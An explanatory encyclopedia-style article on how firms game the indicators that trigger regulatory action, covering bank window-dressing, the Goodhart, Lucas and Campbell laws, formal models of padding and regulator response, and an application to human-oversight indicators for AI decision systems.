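# Gaming of indicators that trigger regulatory action

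## Indicators, thresholds and the ways to meet them

Regulators often decide whether to act based on numbers that firms report about themselves. A firm games such a number when it changes the number without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. The best-known example is in banking. Suppose a large bank's capital requirement rises with its size and its links to other banks, as measured on 31 December. In the last weeks of the year, the bank cuts its trading positions, reports the smaller figures, and then rebuilds the positions in January. Its capital requirement falls, even though the bank is as risky as before for nearly all of the year.

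The capital rules for large American banks work much like this. Banks above a certain score for systemic importance count as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and must hold extra capital, a surcharge that rises with the score. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, explain that the basic score combines twelve quantities, covering areas such as size, complexity and links to other financial firms, and that the Federal Reserve uses fourth-quarter figures. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan on brink of 4% G-Sib surcharge* that JP Morgan's score had risen from 728.17 to 731.51 by the end of September, which put it in line for a 4% surcharge unless it shrank by the end of the year. Banks do tend to shrink before the year ends. Risk.net reported in *US banks slashed G-Sib scores in Q4 2018*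 that seven of the eight American G-SIBs lowered their scores that quarter and that all eight kept the same capital buffer.

The score is an *indicator*, a reported number that stands for something harder to observe, here the harm that a bank's collapse would do to everyone else. The score at which a higher surcharge begins is a *threshold*. The fourth quarter is the *reporting date*, which can be a whole period or a single day. The length of the period matters. For example, banks report one ingredient of the American scoring system, the money they borrow short-term from other institutions, as a daily average over the whole year, so Berry and colleagues did not expect it to dip in the fourth quarter.

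A year-end dip does not prove gaming, either. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, attributed only about half of the year-end contraction it observed to deliberate adjustment, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*.

### Four ways to meet a threshold

A firm close to a threshold can get to the right side of it in four ways.

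| Way | What the firm does | Lawful? | Underlying risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Closes a risky business for good, or raises more capital | Yes | Falls |
| Temporary change (window-dressing) | Cuts activity around the reporting date and restores it afterwards | Usually, if the threshold applies only on that date | Unchanged for most of the year |
| Reclassification | Moves or relabels an activity so that the rule no longer applies to it | Often, if the new label is accurate | Unchanged |
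| Misreporting | States a false figure | No, where the law requires an accurate report | Unchanged |

Everything here except real improvement is gaming, lawful or not.

Whether window-dressing breaks a rule depends on how the regulator wrote the threshold. The leverage ratio, for example, is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, with no weighting for risk. The international standard requires the ratio to stay at or above 3% at all times, but banks need only calculate it for publication at the end of each quarter. A bank that falls to 2.8% in mid-quarter and recovers by quarter-end has therefore broken the standard, even though its published figure meets the minimum. A bank that runs at 4% and reports 5% on the last day has complied throughout, though its published figure overstates its usual ratio. The Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018)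 condemned both practices, calling window-dressing "unacceptable" and telling banks to stop making transactions whose only purpose was to improve the ratio on reporting days. But the Committee's decisions have no legal force of their own and depend on member countries to carry them out. The Committee has since gone further on the G-SIB score, finalising amendments against window-dressing on 16 October 2026, as the Bank for International Settlements announced in *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

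Reclassification has a long history in finance. If a central bank limits one kind of deposit, a commercial bank can offer customers a similar one that falls outside the definition, leaving them with about as much to spend as before. McIntyre (2000), in a short note on the history of the subject, cites a reference book's remark that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". The new asset may be legal and honestly described, even though the regulator has lost sight of it.

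Misreporting means giving a false figure. It is worse in law than window-dressing but easier to detect, because an auditor can find the error by comparing the figure with the firm's books. A window-dressed figure is correct, so the same check will show no error.

Real improvement can be hard to tell from gaming without first deciding what the indicator was for. Berry and colleagues found that American G-SIBs lowered their scores mainly by reducing one component, the notional amount (roughly, the face value) of the derivatives they trade privately rather than on an exchange. This fits reports that the banks relied heavily on compression, in which the parties cancel contracts that offset each other and write a replacement with a smaller face value, leaving market risk unchanged. If the notional amount is meant to measure market risk, compression is gaming. But a failed bank with fewer contracts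 is arguably simpler to wind up, so if the indicator is meant to measure that kind of complexity, compression is a real improvement, at least until new contracts accumulate.

### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Three writers of the 1970s gave the general problem its usual names. Their claims differ in ways that affect what to expect from a regulated firm.

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. That year he gave a paper on British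 monetary management at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. It included the law, which he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart said his law rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis, and what he saw could have other explanations. The oil shock and a property boom and bust had just shaken the economies he observed. The relationships could also have weakened for a purely statistical reason. Whoever picks the best-looking of several relationships is picking partly for luck, which does not carry over. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the "regressional" form of the problem, and it can occur even if nobody reacts to the measure. Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, summarised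 in the Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, provided somewhat better evidence for the law. In each country, the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones, which suggested that people responded differently to a measure once it was a target. Luck in the original choice of measure could still explain part of that difference.

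Goodhart's law does not require bad faith. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April might well predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. Ring sales would then stop predicting births, even though the correlation had been genuine and no couple had set out to deceive the government.

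Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gave an argument for the kind of breakdown Goodhart had observed. Economists at the time described an economy with an equation of the form $y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$. The economy's state in the next period depends on its present state $y_t$, policy and other outside forces $x_t$, random shocks $\varepsilon_t$, and fixed parameters $\theta$ estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ the same. Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects how people make decisions, such as how much to save or produce, and that these decisions depend on the policy people expect. This makes $\theta$ a function $\theta(\lambda)$ of the policy rule $\lambda$, so the old estimates no longer hold when the rule changes.

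His example of the trade-off between inflation and output shows how this happens. A seller sees the price of his own goods rise but cannot tell whether demand for them has risen or all prices have, so he hedges by producing a little more. As long as average inflation stays the same, economists will find that output is higher in years when inflation is higher. If the government then raises inflation permanently to exploit this, sellers come to expect the higher rate and stop mistaking it for higher demand, and output returns to its earlier level.

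Lucas's essay also accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but denied that this made them any use for comparing policies. An indicator might therefore have an excellent record of predicting trouble and still fail once a rule depends on it. Lucas thought economists had some hope of working out how people would respond to a rule if the government announced it and people understood it, so policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". For this reason, Steele calls Goodhart's law more pessimistic than Lucas's argument. Firms can plan around a threshold that is published and stable, but Lucas's argument implies that a regulator has little chance of predicting how they will respond to any other kind.

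Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, was writing about people who cheat, whereas Goodhart's and Lucas's arguments do not require cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant quote his law and note that it arguably came before Goodhart's. According to Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

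The second part sets Campbell apart, because in it he claims that the activity suffers as well as the number. One of his cases was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Police could raise it by not recording complaints, which was hard to catch because nobody else kept a list. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, including, it seems, some that he had not committed. Justice got worse even as the clearance rate improved. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but there is a parallel in banking. The Basel Committee became suspicious of window-dressing partly because money and derivatives markets had grown more volatile around quarter-ends, so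 the practice may disturb the markets as well as the published ratios.

### The popular version

Most people know the idea from the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities, drawing on an essay about accountability by Keith Hoskin. Her example was that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

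Taken alone, though, the sentence claims more than Goodhart did. He wrote that statistical regularities, meaning relationships between one thing and another, "tend to" collapse, whereas her claim covers measures of any kind and has no such qualifier. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* gives a counterexample. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce the number of smallpox cases, that number remains a good measure of how many cases there are. The essay adds that Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 law that gave New Zealand its inflation target, so he can hardly have thought that every target ruins its measure.

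A reader of the essay replied that smallpox counts include only the cases that someone detects and reports, so an official could lower them by testing less. That danger is real, but it is misreporting or something close to it, and a second count by someone with no stake in the result would help. A second count would not help if the indicator was only a stand-in and no longer tracks the thing it stood for, because one would learn little about that thing even from a perfect measurement of the indicator.

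### The question about human oversight of AI

Measures of human control over AI are stand-ins of this sort. When an AI system makes or recommends decisions about loans, medical treatment or benefits, a regulator may want to know how much control people still have. It cannot observe this directly, but it could ask for a *human-oversight indicator*, such as the share of decisions that a person reviews, or the *override rate*, which is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change or reject. Suppose a firm faced an inspection or a restriction on its use of AI if its figure fell below a set value. How would firms keep the figure up, how much human control would remain, and which rules would make real oversight the easiest way to do so?

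No regulator has tried such a threshold at scale, so the answer has to be inferred from places where numbers already trigger action. Goodhart's original wording gives some reason to worry even before looking at that evidence. Firms that review more decisions today may keep more control over them, but if they do, that relationship arose while little depended on the number of reviews. A reviewer who approves each recommendation after two seconds adds as much to that number as one who reads the file.

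## Models of how a trigger changes the indicator

Suppose a regulator asks every firm that uses AI to decide benefit claims how many decisions in each hundred a person reviews. In some of these reviews somebody reads the file, and in others somebody approves the recommendation after two seconds. Let $\theta$ stand for the number of real reviews per hundred and $m$ for the number of two-second approvals. The firm reports the total, $x=\theta+m$. The regulator sees only $x$ and would like to know $\theta$. (In Lucas's equation $\theta$ stood for estimated parameters. From here on it is the true value of whatever the regulator cares about.)

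Padding the figure by $m$ costs the firm $m^2/(2g)$, where $g$ is the firm's skill at gaming. Because the cost is quadratic, each additional unit of padding costs more than the last. That seems reasonable if any firm can easily fake a few cases but needs extra staff and a convincing explanation to fake dozens. How $x$ changes then depends on how the regulator uses it.

### A threshold

Say the regulator inspects every firm that reports less than a threshold $T$, and avoiding an inspection is worth $B$ to the firm. A firm whose true value is already $T$ or more has no reason to pad. A firm below $T$ can report the truth and accept the inspection, or it can pad by exactly its shortfall, $T-\theta$. Any other amount wastes money. It pads if the cost, $(T-\theta)^2/(2g)$, is no more than $B$, or in other words if

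$$T-\theta\le\sqrt{2gB}.$$

Let $T=10$, $B=8$ and $g=1$, with money in millions of euros. The square root is then 4, so every firm with a true value from 6 to 10 reports exactly 10. A firm at 9 pays €0.5 million to do this. A firm at 6 pays €8 million, which equals its gain. A firm at 5.9 would have to pay €8.4 million, so it reports 5.9 and accepts inspection.

Suppose 200 such firms have true values spread evenly from 0 to 20, with ten firms to each point. Their reports would be spread evenly too if nothing depended on them. With the threshold in place, 40 firms report exactly 10 and none reports a value between 6 and 10. This is *bunching*, an unusually large number of reports just on the favourable side of a threshold. The regulator meant to pass 100 firms but passes 140, and 29% of the 140 fall short of its standard.

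The indicator becomes less accurate over only part of its range. Reports of 3 and 15 are still exact, but a report of 10 means only that the true value is between 6 and 10, with an average of 8. The regulator therefore loses information in the one part of the range where it has a decision to make.

Researchers can also infer $gB$ from the gap in the reports. If the gap starts at 6, then no firm finds it worthwhile to pad by more than 4, which means that $gB=8$. Anyone who knows what it is worth to avoid an inspection can then work out $g$. In real data, such as the scores of large banks, the gap is only a dip, because firms differ in $g$ and cannot always hit the threshold exactly. A more basic difficulty is that a firm that hired reviewers and really did rise from 6 to 10 would land in the same pile, so bunching shows that firms respond to a threshold but not whether they do so by padding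 or by improving.

Harsher consequences lead firms further from the trigger to game the indicator. If avoiding inspection is worth €32 million instead of €8 million, the reach doubles from 4 to 8, and a firm with two real reviews per hundred will report ten.

If every firm has $g=1$ and the regulator knows it, the regulator can restore perfect sorting by raising the threshold to $T=14$, because the firms that find it worthwhile to reach 14 are exactly those with a true value of at least 10. But 40 firms with true values between 10 and 14, which meet the regulator's real standard, now have to pad to show it, at an average cost of about €2.7 million each, and an honest firm at 12 that refuses to pad is inspected.

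Adjusting the threshold also fails when firms differ in their skill at gaming, because no single threshold classifies them all correctly. Suppose half of the firms are clumsy at gaming ($g=1/4$, a reach of 2) and half are skilled ($g=4$, a reach of 8). With the threshold at 14, clumsy firms with true values between 10 and 12 fail although they meet the standard, and skilled firms with true values between 6 and 10 pass although they do not.

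So far a firm could only pad. Suppose it can also hire reviewers and raise its true value by $r$, at a cost of $r^2/(2h)$, where $h$ is how good it is at improving. The cheapest way to close a shortfall is to pad and improve in the ratio $g$ to $h$. With $g=1$ and $h=1/3$, a firm that is 4 short of the threshold pads by 3, improves by 1, and pays €6 million. If the regulator then makes padding three times as expensive, the ratio becomes one to one. A firm that is 3 short now improves by 1.5 instead of 0.75. But the firm that is 4 short would have to pay €12 million to pass, so it gives up and does not improve at all. Making an indicator harder to game therefore leads firms near the threshold to improve more, but can lead those far below it to improve less unless the regulator also makes improvement cheaper.

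Manheim and Garrabrant would class the padding as an "adversarial" Goodhart effect, which arises because someone's goals differ from the regulator's. In the variety closest to this case, the regulator ties an incentive to the metric, and the agent then finds another cause of the metric that the regulator had not noticed or had assumed was constant. Here that cause is the two-second approval. They call this variety the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

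### A reward for every unit

A cliff at 10 makes the last few points before it very valuable. The regulator could instead spread the same €8 million evenly from 6 to 14, so that each point is worth €1 million, perhaps by making inspections gradually rarer as the figure rises. More firms would then have a reason to pad their figures, but each would have less reason to pad them by a lot.

Let $\beta$ be the reward for each unit of $x$. A firm goes on padding until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

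$$m=g\beta.$$

With $g=1$ and $\beta=1$, a firm inside the range pads by 1, at a cost of €0.5 million. Under the threshold, some firms padded by 4.

If $g$ is the same for everyone, every firm reports its true value plus the same amount, and the regulator can recover the true values by subtracting that amount. This kind of gaming causes no bunching, and after the correction every firm is in its correct position.

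*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works this out for prediction models with many inputs. A statistician fits a model to data from people who had no reason to game it, then publishes the model. Each person in the next group wants a high prediction and can alter their inputs at a cost the statistician knows. If the cost depends on the absolute size of the alteration, as it does here, the statistician can keep all the model's slopes and lower only the constant. The predictions are then as accurate as they would be without gaming.

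Costs may also depend on the size of the alteration relative to the true figure. Hennessy and Goodhart think this is more reasonable in many contexts, such as financial statements, where a large company can presumably hide a given sum more easily than a small one. People then inflate their figures by a percentage, and the statistician has to lower the slope. Suppose that in the clean data each unit of the input adds 2 to the outcome, and that under a published slope of $b$ people inflate their inputs by a fraction $b$. The statistician needs $b(1+b)=2$, so she publishes a slope of 1. Everybody doubles their inputs, so each true unit still adds 2 to the predicted outcome.

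Their general method is to try a set of coefficients, predict how people would respond to it, and judge the coefficients by the data that would result. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) also includes the cost of manipulating each input in the estimation, so that the decision rule stays accurate even when everyone can read it.

Hennessy and Goodhart also found that ridge regression, a common method in machine learning, gives some protection from gaming even when the modeller hasn't planned for it. The method limits the sum of the squared coefficients so that a model does not fit the noise in its training data. When the costs of gaming are quadratic and equal across the inputs, the error that gaming adds to a naive prediction is proportional to that same sum, so a tight limit also restricts this error. For the same reason, a regulator can reduce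 the error by spreading weight over several indicators, as long as firms have to manipulate each one separately. A weight of 4 on one indicator gives an error proportional to 16, while a weight of 1 on each of four indicators gives an error proportional to 4.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's equilibrium, every firm still pads its numbers even though the statistician accounts for the padding, because any firm that stopped would look worse than it is. The money spent on padding is wasted. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste and so sets a looser limit on the coefficients than a planner who also counts the firms' costs.

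The constant can repair the indicator only because every firm pads by the same amount. Suppose now that $g$ varies from firm to firm and has nothing to do with the true value. A high report can come from a firm with many real reviews or from one that is good at padding, and the regulator cannot tell which. If it collected the true values and drew the best straight line for predicting $\theta$ from $x$, the slope would be

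$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\theta}{\operatorname{Var}\theta+\beta^2\operatorname{Var}g}.$$

Let $\operatorname{Var}\theta=4$ and $\operatorname{Var}g=1$. With no reward the slope is 1, so a firm that reports ten more reviews than another really has ten more. At $\beta=1$ the slope is 0.8, so the regulator should expect a reported difference of ten to reflect a real difference of eight. At $\beta=2$ the slope is 0.5. In this set-up the slope also equals the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences between firms, so at $\beta=2$ half of the variation comes from differences in review and half from differences in skill at gaming.

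Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, showed that this holds well beyond linear and quadratic functions. As the reward for a high figure rises, the figure reflects more of people's ability to game and less of what they would have done without the reward. They also pointed out that showing the figure to more people can make it less informative for those who already had it, which matters for anything a regulator publishes. Suppose the regulator's use of the review figure gives firms a reward of 1 per unit, and then large customers start choosing suppliers by the same figure, which adds another 1. The slope of the regulator's indicator falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the regulator has changed nothing.

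When $g$ varies between firms, it also worsens Manheim and Garrabrant's "regressional" effect, because firms are then selected for skill at gaming as well as luck. If a regulator exempts the top tenth of firms, those firms will, on average, do more real review than the rest and also be better at gaming.

### How strongly to respond

A regulator that knows all this might conclude that it only needs to discount the indicator by the right amount, which is slightly more than one would infer from the data.

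Suppose the regulator grants each firm $y$ points of freedom from inspection and wants $y$ to equal the firm's true value $\theta$. Its rule is $y=\beta x$ plus a constant, and each point of $y$ is worth €1 million to the firm. So $\beta$ is now both the strength of the regulator's response and the firm's reward for padding. Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, measuring error by the average of $(y-\theta)^2$.

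A regulator that starts from clean data finds a slope of 1 and sets $\beta=1$. Firms then start padding, so the regulator finds a slope of 0.8 in fresh data and lowers $\beta$ to 0.8. That reduces the padding, so the next slope is 0.86, and the one after that is 0.84. The process settles near 0.85, which Frankel and Kartik call the *fixed point* because $\beta$ then equals the slope measured while firms are responding to that $\beta$.

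At the fixed point the regulator makes the best possible use of the data it has, but it could still reduce its error by accepting a slightly suboptimal use of better data. The table gives the error under each rule for the same variances of 4 and 1, assuming the regulator always sets the constant correctly.

| Rule | Response $\beta$ | Slope in the data that result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
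| Ignore the indicator | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Trust the clean data | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Commit to the best response | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Part of the error comes from padding, which muddles the data, and the rest comes from using the data with the wrong slope. The second part is zero at the fixed point, and because this is its minimum, a small step away adds very little to it. The same step immediately reduces padding. Lowering the slope from 0.85 to 0.77 cuts the first part from 0.61 to 0.52 and adds only 0.05 to the second.

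The regulator will find it hard to keep its response at 0.77. An analyst who reruns the regression will then find a slope of 0.87 and correctly report that the regulator is responding too little to its own data. If the regulator follows this advice, firms will pad more and its response will drift back to 0.85. It gains from responding less only if firms believe that it will resist the advice every year. A lender in a competitive market can hardly do so, because its rivals would use the information it ignored. A regulator has no such rivals, so it is better placed to resist. Keeping the formula secret is another option, but it has problems of its own.

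Most of the reduction in error comes from noticing the gaming at all, which in this example cuts the error from 1 to 0.61. The commitment reduces the error by about 8% compared with the fixed point. In Frankel and Kartik's example, where true values and gaming ability vary equally, the reduction is about 9%, with a fixed point of 0.68, a best response of 0.59 and a slope in the later data of 0.74. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, likewise found little difference between the two kinds of rule when borrowers' costs of gaming are quadratic.

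The gain can be much larger if the worst firms are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online shops, where a seller who buys fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. It is plausible for regulated firms too. In an extreme case they work out, weak firms inflate their figures so much at the fixed point that they almost catch up with strong ones, and the reports become nearly identical and almost useless to the regulator. With a weaker response, the differences between the reports shrink but do not vanish, and the regulator can infer the true values from them almost perfectly.

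The regulator should also respond more strongly in some cases. Frankel and Kartik treat padding as pure waste. If a higher $x$ is worth something in itself, because some of the extra reviews are real, the regulator has a reason to reward it more, and that reason may outweigh the reasons to reward it less. The same is true if the regulator values the ability to game the indicator. A college might, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses, but it is hard to see why an inspector of AI systems would.

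Gamba and Hennesy describe a stranger exception. In one version of their model, a borrower can either raise a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone, which causes trouble for the lender when some borrowers raise it and others don't. If the figure strongly predicts default, the lender can do best by giving it more weight than it should have, enough that every borrower finds it worthwhile to cheat. The lender then subtracts the fixed amount from everyone's figure and predicts as well as if cheating were impossible. Raising the threshold from 10 to 14 works the same way and has the same weakness, because everybody has to game, including people who would rather not. A regulator could hardly defend a rule on human oversight that worked only if every firm padded its figures.

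### When the regulator's action works

An indicator can also stop predicting harm because the regulator has prevented the harm.

In the 1980s several officials of the Federal Reserve proposed to guide monetary policy by commodity prices, on the ground that these gave early warning of inflation. Economists tested the idea by checking how well commodity prices had forecast inflation in the past. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, argued that such tests could not settle the matter in either direction. His simplest example has inflation $\pi$ in the next period depending on a warning sign $s$, the central bank's action $u$, and a shock $\varepsilon$ that nobody can foresee:

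$$\pi=s+u+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the bank offsets a fraction $\lambda$ of the warning sign $s$, so that $u=-\lambda s$. Inflation is then $(1-\lambda)s+\varepsilon$. Let the variance of $s$ be 4 and that of $\varepsilon$ be 1. The following table shows the results of regressing inflation on $s$.

| Share of the warning offset, $\lambda$ | Slope of inflation on $s$ | Share of variation in inflation that $s$ explains | Variance of inflation |
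|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $\lambda=1$ the bank does its job perfectly and the warning sign predicts nothing. If the bank then ignored the sign, as an economist might advise, the variance of inflation would go back up to 5.

The shares of 0.8 and 0.5 also appeared when firms padded their reports and the reward rose from 1 to 2. Someone who sees only that an indicator's correlation with the truth has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore cannot tell whether firms are gaming it or the regulator is succeeding. The harm itself distinguishes the two, because the variance of inflation falls from 5 to 2 when the central bank offsets half of the warning, while firms' true values don't change when they pad their reports.

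The same could easily happen with human review. Suppose that firms with few real reviews wrongly refuse more claims. The regulator makes these firms hire reviewers until their error rate is no worse than other firms'. A few years later, an evaluator compares firms' original review figures with their present error rates, finds no relationship, and recommends dropping the indicator. The relationship is missing because the policy removed it, but the evaluator has wrongly concluded that the indicator doesn't predict errors.

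Woodford also thought little of having the evaluator recommend that the regulator keep responding exactly as it does now. Following this advice requires knowing what the present response is, and he doubted that even the Federal Reserve could always describe its own. He wondered whether a new member of its board would have to adopt their predecessor's opinions.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a "causal" Goodhart effect, in which the regulator's intervention changes the relationship. They note that it can happen even if the regulator understands everything correctly. For example, someone who builds many windmills according to an accurate map of wind speeds will slow the wind enough to make the map wrong.

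Woodford's example is also a simple case of the Lucas critique. The equation $\pi=s+u+\varepsilon$ holds under every policy in the table, so economists would call it *structural*. The slope in the second column is not structural, because it equals $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is the policy. Someone who estimated the slope while $\lambda$ was 1 would find a slope of zero and wrongly predict that inflation would not change if the bank stopped paying attention.

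In this version only the central bank changes its behaviour. Woodford's second example adds the public's response, which was Lucas's main concern. In this example the bank cannot see $s$, but a private forecaster can. The forecaster publishes an honest forecast of inflation, which the bank uses as its indicator.

Suppose the pressure on inflation is 6. At first the bank does nothing and the forecaster predicts 6. The bank then decides to offset the forecast one for one. Knowing this, the forecaster predicts 3, because a forecast of 3 leads to an offset of 3, which leaves inflation of 3. The bank realises that the real pressure is twice the forecast and starts to offset two for one, so the forecaster lowers the forecast to 2. The bank moves to three for one, the forecast drops to 1.5, and the process never settles. If the bank did cancel the pressure completely, the correct forecast would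 be zero whatever the pressure was, and the forecast would give the bank nothing to act on.

The bank could get close to its aim by reacting very strongly to tiny movements in the forecast, but Woodford did not find that attractive, since it would give the forecaster extreme power over the economy. The bank would do far better to observe $s$ directly, if it could. A regression would not reveal this advantage, because the forecast and $s$ are perfectly correlated and predict inflation equally well.

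Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same difficulty in a fuller model, with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both supply and demand. If a central bank insists on keeping private forecasts of inflation exactly on target, there is typically no equilibrium in which people's expectations are consistent with how the economy then behaves. Rules that come close to this are likely to work badly. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to the opposite problem of allowing many self-consistent sets of expectations. Bernanke and Woodford still thought that private forecasts could contain useful information, but not that a central bank could use them in place of its own structural model.

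### Which indicators survive use

Woodford therefore distinguished between two kinds of indicator. The first kind measures a cause of the harm, or responds to that cause directly, whether or not anybody has noticed it. The second kind responds only because people expect the harm. The 1980s proposals favoured the second kind because markets react quickly to news, but Woodford thought the first kind safer.

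To show why, he compared two indicators in a small model of the economy. The model economy is disturbed by changes in how much money the public wants to hold, which the central bank cannot observe. Output and the gap between short-term and longer-term interest rates both react to these changes immediately, so they forecast inflation equally well. The bank can respond to output as strongly as it needs to make the economy as steady as it wants. But if it responds too strongly to the interest-rate gap, expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. When people come to expect inflation for no particular reason, interest rates move, and the bank mistakes the movement for a sign of a money shortage. It then creates more money, which causes the inflation people expected.

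A regulator of AI would be in the same position if it judged firms by the premiums insurers charge to cover the firms' mistakes. The premium might be an excellent predictor of wrongful refusals as long as the regulator ignored it. Once insurers knew that a high premium would bring in inspectors who would fix the firm's problems, they would have less reason to charge one. The number of trained reviewers per thousand claims does not have this problem, because it does not depend on what anyone expects the regulator to do. Frankel and Kartik mention related work by Bond and Goldstein on financial markets, in which prices become less informative about what officials want to know if traders expect the officials to look at prices and then intervene.

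Some indicators react to the regulator's action. Woodford's deliberately absurd example is a central bank that raises its interest rate whenever the yield on Treasury bills is high. The yield has been a good predictor of inflation, but it goes up whenever the bank raises its rate, so each increase would trigger another. An inspectorate could make the same mistake less obviously. If it sends more inspectors to firms with many recorded faults, and inspectors are the ones who record faults, those firms will keep looking like the worst.

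Being close to the cause protects an indicator from the regulator's success and from other people's forecasts, but not from padding. Having more trained reviewers improves review, for example, but a firm can raise the count by sending its sales staff on an afternoon's course. Whether an indicator stays informative despite padding depends on the costs $g$ and $h$ in the earlier models: how much it costs a firm to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure, compared with changing both, and how much firms differ in this. Frankel and Kartik similarly argue that if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of their credit they are using this month, a credit score should put more weight on the first and less on the second than a regression would suggest.

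Even a hard-to-fake measure of a real cause can fail if a rule pushes it far outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "extremal" effect. Suppose that among firms reviewing between 5% and 20% of their decisions, those that review more make fewer mistakes, and the regulator concludes that every firm should review all its decisions. A reviewer with 40 files in an eight-hour day can spend twelve minutes on each, but one with 480 files has only one minute for each. Even an honest firm's reviews then become nearly as cursory as the two-second approvals of a dishonest firm.

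## Bank balance sheets around reporting dates

Researchers can test some of these predictions on banks. Several capital rules use a bank's figures on a single day, but supervisors and clearing banks also hold figures for the days or quarters in between, so researchers can measure how much a bank's reported size differs from its usual size. Nobody could do this for a firm that reported its human reviews once a year and kept no other record.

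### How a bank shrinks for a day

In a repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The party that lends the cash calls the same deal a reverse repo. Many banks do both at once, for example by borrowing cash from money market funds and lending it to hedge funds.

A hypothetical bank has €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures, so its leverage ratio is 4%. Its exposures include €100 billion that it borrowed overnight from money market funds and lent overnight to hedge funds. On the last trading day of March, it renews neither loan. The hedge funds repay the bank, the bank repays the money market funds, and its exposures fall to €900 billion. Its capital is still €40 billion, so it reports a ratio of 4.44%. The next day it makes both deals again, and the ratio returns to 4%.

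This is easy to do because an overnight loan ends the next day unless the bank renews it. In the earlier model, $g$ is large. It also works much better on the leverage ratio than on ratios that weight assets by risk. Bassi, Behn and colleagues, who studied repo at the European Central Bank, point out that cash has a risk weight of zero, so holding less of it doesn't improve a risk-weighted ratio.

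A bank can also sell bonds that it had financed with repo, repay the loan with the proceeds, and buy bonds again in the new quarter. Or it can keep lending but change how the loans count. If a bank lends to and borrows from the same clearing house, it can often report only the difference. *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* (Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) found that dealers in the United States move lending into central clearing at quarter-ends, probably for this reason. One type of centrally cleared lending rose by more than $250 billion at each of the last two quarter-ends in the study. The hedge funds that borrow from these dealers still get their money, so this is closer to reclassifying loans than to temporarily cutting them.

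### What daily repo data show

Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 on the American tri-party repo market, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Before each quarter-end, dealers owned by non-American banks withdrew about $170 billion on average, roughly 10% of the market, and they returned soon after. During the 2008 crisis, the market had shrunk by only $76 billion. Most of the quarter-end fall was in loans against the safest securities, such as Treasury bonds, so a loss of confidence in the collateral is unlikely to explain it.

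Munyan's evidence suggests that the dealers, rather than the lenders, caused the fall. Some earlier research had attributed it to money market funds needing cash at quarter-end to pay investors who were withdrawing money. A fund that is short of cash should lend less to all its dealers, so Munyan compared dealers that borrowed from the same lender. The fall still came from the non-American dealers, and a dealer's leverage in the previous quarter strongly predicted how much it would cut its borrowing. Money market funds were also left with about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they could not invest anywhere, which is hard to explain if they had wanted the cash back.

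The European data show the timing in more detail. Bassi and colleagues tracked the euro repo of 36 large euro area banks daily from September 2016 to June 2021. The amount that counted towards the banks' balance sheets fell by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before quarter-ends, and by up to 25%, or €132 billion, before year-ends. It fell at every period-end in the sample.

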